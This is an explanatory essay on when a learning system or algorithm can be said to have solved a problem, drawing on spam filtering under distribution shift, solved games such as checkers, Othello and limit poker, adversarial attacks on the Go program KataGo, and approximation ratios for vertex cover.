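# When a learning system can be said to have solved a problem

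## What a problem is and what a learning system does

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes out. These programs sort mail, flag stolen cards, recommend films and play games, often very well. It is harder to say whether they also *solve* the problems people set them. A program may give right answers for years because of some condition that nobody wrote into the problem, and go wrong once that condition no longer holds.

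To build a spam filter, researchers collect thousands of messages, mark each one as spam or legitimate, and fit a program to the marks. *A review of spam email detection* (Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) describes many such filters with accuracies above 90 per cent, including one from 2020 that reached 98.70 per cent. Yet email users still report frauds that arrived as spam. Part of the explanation is that the 2020 filter was tested on messages from 2000 to 2010, and spammers have changed their habits since. They put the text into an image, where a filter that reads words cannot find it, or they misspell telltale words and pad the message with innocent ones. The reviewers fitted filters to five collections from 2000 to 2010 and then ran them on mail from as late as 2018. Error rates went as high as 48.81 per cent, which is about what random guessing would give.

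The filters were the same programs throughout. One could say that such a filter solved the problem of recognising spam and later stopped solving it, that it only ever solved some narrower problem, or that it never solved a problem at all. Choosing between these descriptions requires some account of what a problem is.

### Well-defined and ill-structured problems

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave a strict account in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956). He called a problem well defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but if the solution is incorrect, the test may either reject it or run forever.

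McCarthy then put all such problems into one form. Given a procedure *f* and a target *r*, the task is to find an input *n* for which *f*(*n*) = *r*. If the procedure multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and the target is 91, the answer is 7 and 13, which anyone can check by multiplying. One general method is to try every possible input. Because some computations never end, the machine has to run each candidate for a few steps, move on, and come back to it later. This method finds an answer wherever one exists, but it can never establish that there is none. McCarthy regarded it as useless in practice and compared it to looking for a proof by going through all possible English essays. A problem can therefore be well defined even when nobody has a workable way of solving it. He also pointed out that the method has no notion of partial success, so it provides no way to tell that a candidate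 is close.

McCarthy granted that some worthwhile problems fall outside his definition. Their answers are more or less satisfactory, and nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be better. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, treated such cases more fully in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He listed six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical way of applying it. The others require, roughly, that the solver can represent every relevant state, move and piece of knowledge, that its picture of the outside world is accurate, and that all of this takes a practicable amount of computing. Designing a house meets almost none of these requirements. The client supplies a budget and a number of rooms, but no test picks out the right drawing, and many of the requirements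 occur to the architect only during the work.

Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, trace the distinction to the psychologist Walter Reitman in 1964 and illustrate it with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a dinner for a guest. In the puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The starting position, legal moves and finished position are all explicit. A host planning a dinner knows roughly what success would be, but not how hungry the guest will be, whether three courses are enough, or how important it is to impress them.

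Simon denied that there is a real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He argued that even chess is well structured only over a single move. A best move exists in principle, but no player can trace all the continuations, so a chess program maximises an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may lose the game. In his view, the world presents people with ill-structured problems, which become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Öllinger and Goel reject this. They reply that the rules of the Tower of Hanoi constitute the puzzle, whereas a host can renegotiate nearly every constraint on a dinner, which can turn out better or worse but has no correct outcome. Reed (2016) takes a view closer to Simon's in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, arguing that the same principles of information processing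 apply to all problems, though they apply differently as problems become less structured.

That dispute is mainly about how people think, but Simon's remark about preparation also helps clarify the meaning of "solve". Someone who turns an ill-structured problem into a well-defined one and then solves it has solved the well-defined version. In spam filtering, for example, what counts as unwanted mail differs from one person to the next, and *Incremental personalized E-mail spam filter using novel TFDCR feature selection* (2019) adds that a person's preferences change with their job and interests. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) stresses the opposite possibility, that the idea of an unwanted message stays the same while the statistics of spam change. When a researcher labels every message in a collection, those labels become the correct answers. The problem is then well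 defined for those messages, and an accuracy of 98.70 per cent describes performance on them.

### Instance, problem and sample

A well-defined problem consists of a stated set of cases, called instances, and a test of whether a proposed answer to any instance is correct. Finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is a problem, and finding it for 30 and 42 is an instance, with the answer 6. A pupil who arrives at 6 by trial and error has solved the instance.

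Euclid's algorithm solves the problem of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Dividing 42 by 30 leaves 12, dividing 30 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Each step preserves the common divisors, because any number that divides both members of a pair also divides the remainder, and any number that divides the smaller member and the remainder also divides the larger. The remainders keep shrinking, so the procedure must stop. This argument covers every pair of positive whole numbers. In *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant uses the algorithm as his model of a method whose behaviour the designer can foresee on all inputs, in contrast to methods that learn.

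By contrast, a program that always gives 1 as the greatest common divisor is right whenever the two numbers share no factor greater than 1. Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that this is true of about 61 per cent of pairs from a very large range (the exact limit is 6/π²). On a thousand random pairs, the program would give roughly 610 correct answers, and a tester could truthfully report that it does fairly well on a sample. Yet it is wrong on every pair of even numbers. McCarthy noticed the same thing about speed. A machine that only guesses one constant is very fast on the instances where that constant is correct, so he concluded that no machine can be as fast as every other machine on every problem.

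A score on a sample may be excellent evidence of how a method will do on further instances drawn the same way. But even a perfect score cannot establish that the method is right on every instance, unless there are few enough instances to test them all. One wrong answer is enough to show that the method is not right on every instance.

### How a learning system is made

The maker of a learning system starts with examples, each pairing an input with the answer the system should give. For a simple spam filter, the input is a list of how many times each word in a fixed vocabulary appears in a message, and the answer is the label "spam" or "legitimate". The maker then chooses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The simplest family has one parameter, a weight, for each word. The program multiplies each count by its word's weight, adds the products, and reports spam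 if the total passes a threshold.

*How we solve problems we don’t fully understand*, an undated post on a university website, explains the idea with the straight line *y* = *mx* + *b*. Lines are the family, *m* and *b* are the parameters, and fitting means finding the values that bring the line closest to a set of points. Artificial neural networks are a far larger family. A network multiplies its input by a table of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function to each result, and repeats this through several layers. It may have millions of parameters.

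Training also needs a score, usually a measure of the total error on the examples. A training procedure repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error. If "prize" turns up mostly in spam, its weight rises without a programmer having to specify that the word is suspicious. The score provides the notion of partial success that McCarthy found lacking in his search through all possible inputs. But the procedure responds only to the score, so anything the maker wanted but left out of the score and the examples doesn't affect the result.

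Low error on the training examples proves little, because a list of those examples with their answers would make no errors. Makers therefore test the finished system on cases held back from training. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) collects typical results for phishing, fraudulent mail that lures people into giving away passwords or money. One detector reached 98 per cent on a set of over 11,000 samples, split 80 to 20 between training and test. Another reached 98.89 per cent accuracy on a collection of 3,416 phishing and 148,950 harmless emails, split 70 to 30. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because harmless mail makes up 97.8 per cent of the collection. On a test portion with the same mix, a program that let every message through would score 97.8 per cent and catch no phishing.

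### When the cases change

A system's training distribution is the mix of cases it learned from, including how often each kind occurs. Held-out cases from the same collection share that mix. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues describe this match between training and test data as a fundamental assumption of learning from marked examples, and one that real settings often violate. Distribution shift is a change between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets in use.

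A shift can be as simple as a change in the proportion of spam in someone's mail, with no change in what spam or legitimate messages look like. Fawcett points out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that the better of two filters on mail that is 80 per cent spam may be the worse one at 40 per cent. Suppose filter A catches 99 of every 100 spam messages but also blocks 10 of every 100 legitimate ones, while filter B catches only 90 and blocks 1. At 80 per cent spam, A sorts 97.2 per cent of all mail correctly and B 91.8 per cent. At 40 per cent spam, A sorts 93.6 per cent correctly and B 95.4 per cent.

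The messages can change too, as they did when spammers moved their text into images. The right answer can also change while the message stays the same, as when someone changes jobs and no longer wants a trade newsletter. Fernando and Komninos express the difference using the probability that an input *x* occurs with the correct answer *y*, P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*), where P(*x*) is how common the input is and P(*y* | *x*) is how likely the answer is given that input. Either factor can change while the other stays the same. If P(*y* | *x*) changes, the model has to be rebuilt, and there may not yet be enough new examples to build it from.

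Random splitting cannot expose any of this. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that data from a single snapshot cannot show drift, however they are divided. The remedy is to train on older cases and test on newer ones, and the results vary widely. *AsmRAG* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software, tests an established detector called EMBER this way. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of malicious files that the detector catches. EMBER's F1 fell mildly, from 0.948 on files from the summer of 2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector started with a poor score of 0.27 and fell to 0.20 by the last of four successive periods. Retraining helped in every period but did not stop the decline. Spam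 and fraud detection is also difficult because spammers and fraudsters study the detectors and change their behavior in response.

### Theoryful and theoryless matters

People use such methods mostly because Euclid's kind is not available. Valiant calls a matter theoryful if there is a good predictive theory of it, and theoryless if there is none. Planetary orbits are theoryful, since Newton's laws let an astronomer predict them accurately, and so is an opponent's hand at cards for a player who calculates the probabilities properly. Most human conduct looks theoryless. There is no equation for succeeding in a job interview or choosing a partner for life. Whether a matter is theoryful depends on what the decision maker knows. Mechanics is theoryful for a physicist but theoryless for a fish, which has to swim without knowing any mechanics.

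Fish swim and worms burrow through soil without any grasp of physics. Valiant claims that living things cope very well with the theoryless by learning from their surroundings, over a lifetime or over generations through evolution, and that computer science can describe the mechanisms. Part of his argument is close to true by definition, because he counts any mechanical process that interacts with an environment as a learning algorithm of the relevant sort. He openly says that the conclusion follows from the breadth of this definition. Machine learning in use provides more substantial support. Shops recommend books to customers although no theory of taste exists, and banks detect suspicious card payments although criminals keep inventing new kinds of fraud. Valiant writes that such predictions need only be useful enough, not perfect or the best possible, a standard close to what Simon called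 satisficing.

Valiant's distinction concerns how an answer is reached, whereas McCarthy's and Simon's distinction between well-defined and ill-structured problems concerns how an answer is tested. Whether a card payment was fraudulent usually has a definite answer, even though there is no theory of fraud. In Simon's example of designing a house, textbook physics gives the heat loss through the walls, but whether the house is a good one remains open. Learning systems are most clearly useful where there is a settled test but no theory. They also work to some extent where a theory exists but the learner lacks it. *How we solve problems we don’t fully understand* gives the example of a polynomial, a sum of powers of *x* with adjustable coefficients, fitted to the positions of an orbiting body. With enough terms, the polynomial follows the orbit closely over the range the data covers, but it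 fails very quickly beyond it.

Valiant insists on specifying what a learning algorithm should achieve before calling it successful. His specification, probably approximately correct learning, requires a small error rate after limited examples and computing, but it does not require good predictions if the world suddenly changes. By that standard, a spam filter trained on mail from 2010 can succeed completely at learning and still misclassify nearly half the mail of a later year. Whether it solved the problem of spam depends on which messages the problem was meant to cover, which a labeled collection of old mail does not specify.

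## Games that are solved, nearly solved or only played well

The rules of a board game fix the starting position, the legal moves and the result of every finished game. In chess, checkers or Go, both players see the whole board and luck plays no part, so every position has a definite value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly. In principle, anyone could find that value by working backwards from finished games. One move before the end, the player to move takes the best result available, and one move before that the opponent does the same. This procedure, called minimax, eventually reaches the opening position and shows whether perfect play leads to a draw or to a win for one side.

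But people have called games solved on very different grounds. In 1962 a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won a single game against Robert Nealy, a Connecticut player who advertised himself as a master. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) recounts that the press then treated checkers as solved. Nealy won a rematch a year later without losing a game, and in 1965 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. Samuel himself was realistic about the program's strength, but as late as 1979 a popular book on the brain called an improved version virtually unbeatable.

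### Allis's three definitions

Researchers now mostly use three definitions from the 1994 doctoral thesis of Victor Allis, a Dutch computer scientist. Under one of them, a game is ultra-weakly solved when the value of the opening position is known, even if no one knows how to achieve it. The standard example is Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. A game of Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never harms its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, as if moving second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player must have the winning strategy. This argument holds for a board of any size, but it does not show which moves to play. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player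 Games*, lists actual winning strategies only for boards up to 9×9, and for the central opening on 10×10.

A weak solution of a game consists of the value of the opening position and a strategy for each player that secures at least that value from the start. Checkers is the best-known example. A strong solution provides such a strategy from every legal position, including those that arise only after bad mistakes. Tic-tac-toe and awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, both have strong solutions. In 2002 John Romein and Henri Bal computed the value and best move for all 889,063,398,406 positions that can occur in awari.

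The weak and strong definitions both require the strategy to run on reasonable computing resources. Without that requirement, chess would count as solved, because minimax would find its value given unlimited time. McCarthy dismissed this kind of solution as useless in practice.

The three definitions describe different problems about the same game. An ultra-weak solution settles a single instance, who wins from the opening position. A weak solution must handle every sequence of moves an opponent might try from there, and a strong solution treats each legal position as a separate instance. A program can therefore solve one of these problems exactly and fall well short of solving another.

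### Checkers

By the 1990s Schaeffer and Lake's own program, Chinook, had a far better claim than Samuel's to have solved checkers. It had lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players in the world, and Schaeffer and Lake considered the game solved in practice. They also knew that to beat Chinook, an opponent had to take it out of its library of opening moves early, into a position whose consequences lay more than about 25 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Very few people could do this, but a proof had to cover their play too.

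There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to arrange pieces on a checkers board, too many to examine, but a proof can skip most of them. Proving that a player can win from a given position requires only one winning move on each of that player's turns, but it must cover every possible reply by the opponent. Alpha-beta search, the standard technique, uses this logic to skip moves that can no longer affect the result. Schaeffer and Lake estimated that about 10¹⁸ positions could plausibly come up and that an ideal proof might visit only the square root of that number, 10⁹, but they noted that the hard part was knowing which ones.

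In 2007, after 18 years and about 10¹⁴ calculations, Schaeffer and several colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. They started from finished positions and stepped backwards one move at a time. A position is a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. Whatever remains when this process stops is a draw. This gave them a database of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forwards from the opening, starting with lines of play that human experts recommended, until they reached positions in the database. This is a weak solution and not a strong one, because the team did not store the positions that the forward search passed through and did not need to examine most other positions with more than ten pieces.

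### Othello

Othello is much larger, with an estimated 10²⁸ positions. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any line of enemy discs between it and another disc of its own colour. In *Othello Is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claimed a weak solution in which perfect play by both sides again leads to a draw.

He began by listing all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images and rotations as the same. He had Edax, an existing Othello program, spend ten seconds or more estimating the value of each. He used the estimates to choose 2,587 positions for which correct predictions would together prove that the opening position is a draw. He proved each prediction by searching on to positions with 36 empty squares, about 1.5 billion of them, and having a modified Edax play every one out exactly. When an estimate turned out wrong, he added the true value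 and worked out which further positions the proof now needed. Edax looked at about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions altogether. The estimates affected where he searched and therefore how long the work took, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their accuracy.

Much of that effort went into positions that a strong player would ignore because one side already seemed clearly ahead. Müller points out that a playing program can follow a few sensible moves for each side, but a solver must consider every move by the losing side, however foolish. Takizawa concluded that one could not save time by trusting the estimate whenever it was lopsided enough. Edax took surprisingly long over some of these positions, possibly because its estimates are systematically wrong for positions that seldom occur in real games.

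Takizawa describes his result as only just meeting the standard for a weak solution. His program looks up its moves in a table until 36 empty squares remain, then uses Edax, which needs a lot of computation for some borderline positions. Whether that amount of computation is reasonable is a matter of judgement.

The claim that Othello is a draw is probably right, but it is less well established than it would be if a second group had reproduced the computation. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, inspected the modified code and approved the changes. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, Delorme (2023) adds that he had tested the original program's endgame solver on thousands of positions and was fairly sure it was correct. That is useful evidence about the software, but he did not rerun the proof. In March 2024 an article in the magazine of the Information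 Processing Society of Japan, *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), warned that the paper had been neither peer reviewed nor replicated. No full rerun seems to have appeared since. Takizawa concedes that a hardware fault could have corrupted a result, though most of the machines had error-correcting memory, and he has published the code and outputs so that others can check them. Expert players had also expected a draw.

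### Semi-strong solutions

A program that weakly solves a game can still miss wins. Takizawa's program will never lose, but if its opponent blunders into a lost position, the program may let the game end in a draw, because it guarantees only a draw from the opening. A strong solution would win from that position, but it would also have to cover vast numbers of positions that arise only when both players blunder.

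*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a standard between weak and strong solutions. One player always makes the best move, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, while the other may make any legal move. The solution must give the exact value of every position that can arise this way, and the best move whenever it is the perfect player's turn. It must do this whether the perfect player moves first or second. Every strong solution meets this standard, and every solution that meets it is also a weak solution.

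Takizawa found a semi-strong solution for Othello on a 6×6 board. An attempt to list every reachable position, as a strong solution requires, ran out of storage after 4 × 10¹² positions. For Connect Four, which already has a strong solution, the semi-strong solution was thousands of times smaller than the strong one. He also distinguishes the table a program needs to play from the additional record an outsider would need to verify it, and the 8×8 result shows that this distinction is important.

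Researchers have so far met the new standard on a smaller board, but the large classic games remain unsolved. Takizawa guessed in 2023 that chess might be next, but thought it could require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines. That same year, Müller's list of near-term challenges included solving Go on a 6×6 board, rather than the usual 19×19.

### Poker and counterfactual regret minimisation

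Card players cannot see each other's hands, which changes what counts as a solution. Someone who bets only on strong cards reveals them, so a good player sometimes bluffs, unpredictably. A strategy therefore gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can distinguish. The usual standard for perfect play is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better on average by switching alone. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, all equilibria give the same average result, called the value of the game.

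Allis's concept of a weak solution carries over to poker as an equilibrium strategy, but his concept of a strong solution doesn't, because a position in the middle of a hand has no unique value. Its value depends on what each player believes about the other's cards, and therefore on how they both play.

In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" a form of Texas hold'em with two players, fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. It is the smallest variant that people play competitively, but a player can face 3.19 × 10¹⁴ different decisions. Counting equivalent hands as one, such as those that differ only by a swap of suits, reduces this to 1.38 × 10¹³. Their program, Cepheus, learned its strategy entirely by playing against itself.

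The method is a version of counterfactual regret minimisation. Regret is how much worse a learner did than the best single fixed choice, judged afterwards. Rock-paper-scissors shows the basic step. If a program plays rock against paper, it loses a point. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a point, so the program records a regret of 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round it chooses in proportion to these totals, playing paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. If it plays scissors against rock, rock would have been better by 1 and paper by 2. The totals become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, which makes the next probabilities one sixth, one half and one third. If two such programs play each other for long enough, the average of their choices approaches an even mixture, which is the equilibrium.

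A hand of poker contains many decisions, and there are too many complete plans for playing it to consider each one. Even a toy version with six cards has more than 10⁸⁶. Counterfactual regret minimisation therefore keeps a separate total for each action at each decision point. The program starts by acting at random everywhere. It then goes through the tree of possible hands and, at every decision point, calculates how much each action would win on average if both players then carried on with their present strategies. From this it subtracts what its present mixture of actions would win. It weights the difference by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead to that point, as though the player had tried to reach it, which is why the method is called counterfactual. It adds the result to the action's total. In the next round it chooses among the actions with positive totals, in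 proportion to their size.

In self-play, both sides work to reduce their regret at each decision point, round after round. The regrets at the separate decision points together put an upper limit on the regret for the whole strategy, so reducing them lowers that limit. Once neither side could have gained much on average from any other fixed strategy, the averages of their strategies are close to an equilibrium.

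Bowling and colleagues used a variant called CFR+. It resets negative totals to zero, so an action that did badly for a long time is played again as soon as it proves useful. They ran it for 1,579 rounds on 200 computers, which took 68.5 days.

The standard theoretical argument covers the average of all the strategies tried during learning, but Cepheus uses the final one. Its developers had only observed, in earlier runs, that final strategies regularly approached perfect play. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) later proved a limit on the new method's regret, which they offered as a hint towards understanding the method's success. The case for Cepheus therefore rests mainly on a measurement the group made after learning ended.

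That measurement is the program's exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent, who knows every probability in the strategy and always makes the most profitable reply, could win against it on average, beyond the value of the game. For years nobody could calculate this for a game of such size, because it seemed to require a pass through the entire tree of possible hands. Researchers found a much faster method in 2011, and Bowling and colleagues checked their implementation of it on small games and against independent calculations. The exploitability of Cepheus was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths. The calculation also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths per game, so the value of the game is known to within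 about two thousandths.

### The lifetime argument

An exploitability of 0.986 is not zero, hence the word "essentially". Bowling and colleagues justify it with a thought experiment in which someone plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. This person uses the best possible strategy against Cepheus and never makes a mistake. The result of a single game varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over *N* games, the standard deviation of the average is 5/√*N*. If the opponent's true advantage is 1.64 of these standard deviations, the opponent will still be level or behind at the end about one time in twenty. For a lifetime of play, the advantage at which this happens is

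(1.64 × 5) / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per game,

or 1.05 units. Cepheus is just below that, and the group concludes that a lifetime of play could not distinguish it with high confidence from an exact solution.

The arithmetic is right, but it supports less than the phrase suggests. A lifetime of play is about 61 million games, in which a perfect opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds on average, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. The opponent would finish ahead in roughly 94 per cent of lifetimes. In nearly half of all lifetimes, it would win enough to reject the hypothesis that Cepheus is perfect at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

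The threshold also depends on how fast a human can play. The expected winnings would reach three standard deviations in about 230 million games, or fewer than four of these lifetimes, and computers can play far faster than people. They can also play each deal twice with the seats exchanged, which removes much of the luck. On the other hand, the thought experiment is a very strict test of Cepheus because it assumes an opponent who knows its strategy completely and never makes a mistake, and no human player comes near that.

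The lifetime standard is best taken as a convention for how small an error must be before people stop caring about it. Someone who prefers a stricter convention can still compare the figure of 0.986 with it.

A program's exploitability is much more informative than its match record. The extended article *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017) gives both the exploitability of earlier programs and their losses to Cepheus in long matches, in the same units per game.

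| Program | Loss to a perfect opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Polaris narrowly won a match against professional players in 2008. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, but a perfect opponent could have won almost twice as much from it as from Polaris. The best programs of those years were still far from perfect play, but only calculating their exploitability revealed how far, since they beat one another by tiny margins that looked like steady progress. Cepheus is almost unbeatable, but it is not designed to exploit opponents' mistakes, so it gains little from weaknesses that a specialised opponent would find.

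### Go

Go programs are now where those earlier poker programs were, although they are much stronger relative to people. KataGo, first published in 2019, was the strongest freely available program when researchers began to attack it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses these suggestions to search possible continuations, and each step of the search is called a visit. KataGo learns by playing against itself, as Cepheus did, and trains its network to imitate the moves that the search prefers and to predict who wins.

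In 2022 researchers trained opponents specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that a new program played huge numbers of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could see how KataGo's network responded to any position, but not the network's parameters. Its first successful strategy, which worked when KataGo played without searching ahead, was to get KataGo to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while doing so could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

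The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired KataGo. This attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before the capture, sometimes until the last move. With 4,096 visits per move, at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 36 of 50. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

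The same attacker loses to human amateurs, because it plays Go badly in general and does well only against programs with this weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of the time against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

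KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Newer networks soon beat the original attacker nearly every time. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against them. One beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, where KataGo is still superhuman. It used a completely different method, inducing KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched further. Another attacker used the ring again and won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

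The same group tried two more thorough defences. They put KataGo through nine alternating rounds of attack and repair, after which it could beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. They also trained a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network was at fault, but this program lost 78 per cent of its games to a ring attack. They suspect self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges.

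These results belong to particular networks at particular settings, the latest from May 2024. By then KataGo's developer had added the newer attacks to its training, and the defences meant that attacks took more compute. Tseng and colleagues thought that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. A later network may therefore do better against these opponents, but that would not show how it would do against an opponent that nobody has trained yet.

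The poker group calculated that no possible opponent can win more than 0.986 units per game on average against their program. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for such a calculation. A successful attack on a Go program gives a lower bound on its exploitability, but a failed attack shows very little. Two perfect players who took each colour equally often, in games without draws, would each win half. Losing 97 per cent of games to one opponent, as KataGo did, is therefore close to the worst possible result. Years of games against strong people and programs before 2022 had given no sign of this weakness.

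The difference comes from the size of the game rather than from learning itself. Cepheus also learned its strategy, with no human games to imitate, but its game is small enough for a computer to calculate how that strategy would do against the opponent best able to exploit it.

### Whether strength was the point

Defenders of Go programs can fairly reply that nobody claimed to have solved Go. KataGo's users wanted a strong opponent and a way to analyse their games, and it provides both. Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman but do not suggest that anyone thought it perfect. They also note that optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go, so KataGo had to have some weaknesses.

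A program that plays a solved game perfectly can still fail to beat weak players. Nine Men's Morris, an old board game that is a draw with best play, has a strong solution. Gévay and Danner (2014) observe in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* that a program using only this solution often draws against novices. It treats all drawn positions as equal, so it enters positions that are difficult for itself and easy for its opponent. Gévay and Danner computed finer distinctions among the draws so that their program would give a fallible player more chances to go wrong. Schaeffer and Lake had proposed this ability as a fourth level, beyond a strong solution.

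The reply successfully defends KataGo's usefulness, but it is a weaker defence of the word "superhuman", at least for anyone who takes the word to mean that people cannot beat the program. It also does not address the use of KataGo for analysis. When a player analyses a position with a threatened ring of stones, KataGo may evaluate the game as won even though a beginner could be shown why it is lost. Such positions were so rare in ordinary play that KataGo's many users had apparently never exploited them in the three years before the attack. For most of those users, the program's advice was as good as they believed, as long as their opponents kept playing normal Go.

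## Approximate solutions with a guarantee

Cepheus plays poker imperfectly, but its exploitability limits how much any opponent can win from it on average. Computer scientists have proved similar limits for many approximate methods, often before anyone had run the methods on real cases.

### The approximation ratio

Suppose a museum wants to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors, with a guard at one or both ends of every corridor. The junctions and corridors form a graph, which is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. A set of points that includes at least one end of every edge is called a vertex cover, and the museum needs the smallest one.

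This problem is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that a fast exact method for it would yield fast exact methods for thousands of other problems, none of which has a known one. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most researchers doubt that a fast exact method exists, so they look for a fast one whose answer is never far from the best.

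The approximation ratio makes "never far" precise. The lecture notes *CS880* (Gergatsouli, 2019) define it as the objective value of the method's answer divided by the lowest possible value, on the instance where this ratio is largest. A ratio of 2 for vertex cover means that the method uses at most twice the minimum number of points on every graph.

A simple method finds a cover at most twice the size of the smallest one. It picks any edge that has neither end in the cover so far, adds both ends, and repeats until no such edge remains. If it picks *k* edges, its cover has 2*k* points. No two of the chosen edges share a point, and every cover must contain at least one end of each, so the smallest cover has at least *k* points. Therefore 2*k* is at most twice the minimum. The argument doesn't require finding the minimum, which is normally unknown, as Oveis Gharan (2018) points out in *CSE421*.

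On a path of four points, a-b-c-d, the points b and c cover all three edges. If the method starts with the edge a-b, it has to take c-d next and ends up with all four points. That is exactly twice the minimum, so no proof could give this method a better guarantee. If it starts with b-c, it finds the minimum. On some graphs the order makes no difference. Inkulu's course note on the method gives the example of two equal groups of points, with every point in one group joined to every point in the other. The method always takes every point, although either group alone would cover all the edges.

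The ratio describes the worst instance, so it may poorly predict how a method does on others. A more natural-looking method repeatedly takes the point that covers the most remaining edges. On the four-point path, this always finds a cover of two points. But Oveis Gharan constructs graphs on which it can make a poor choice at every step and take about 7,000 points where 1,000 would do. On larger graphs of the same kind, the ratio grows without limit. Running both methods and keeping the smaller cover preserves the guarantee of 2.

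Improving on 2 has proved hard. Gergatsouli cites a method with a slightly lower ratio, but its advantage shrinks towards nothing as graphs grow. *An 11/6-Approximation Algorithm for Vertex Cover on String Graphs* (2024) describes it as an open question whether any fast method can achieve a fixed ratio below 2 on all graphs. The Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved claim about the difficulty of approximation, implies that none can. The best result known that doesn't rely on the conjecture, according to Fei, Minzer and Wang in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), is that a ratio below √2, about 1.41, is NP-hard to achieve. Guaranteeing a cover at most 40 per cent larger than the minimum is therefore NP-hard, as is finding the minimum itself.

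These figures apply to all graphs, and a narrower class of graphs may allow a better one. The 11/6 in the title of the 2024 paper is a ratio for string graphs, in which each point stands for a curve on a flat surface and an edge joins two points whose curves meet. The paper also explains why the difficulty of the general problem lies in graphs without triangles. Every cover includes at least two corners of any triangle, so a method that takes all three takes at most one and a half times as many as it needs. It can remove triangles this way until only a triangle-free graph remains to be covered.

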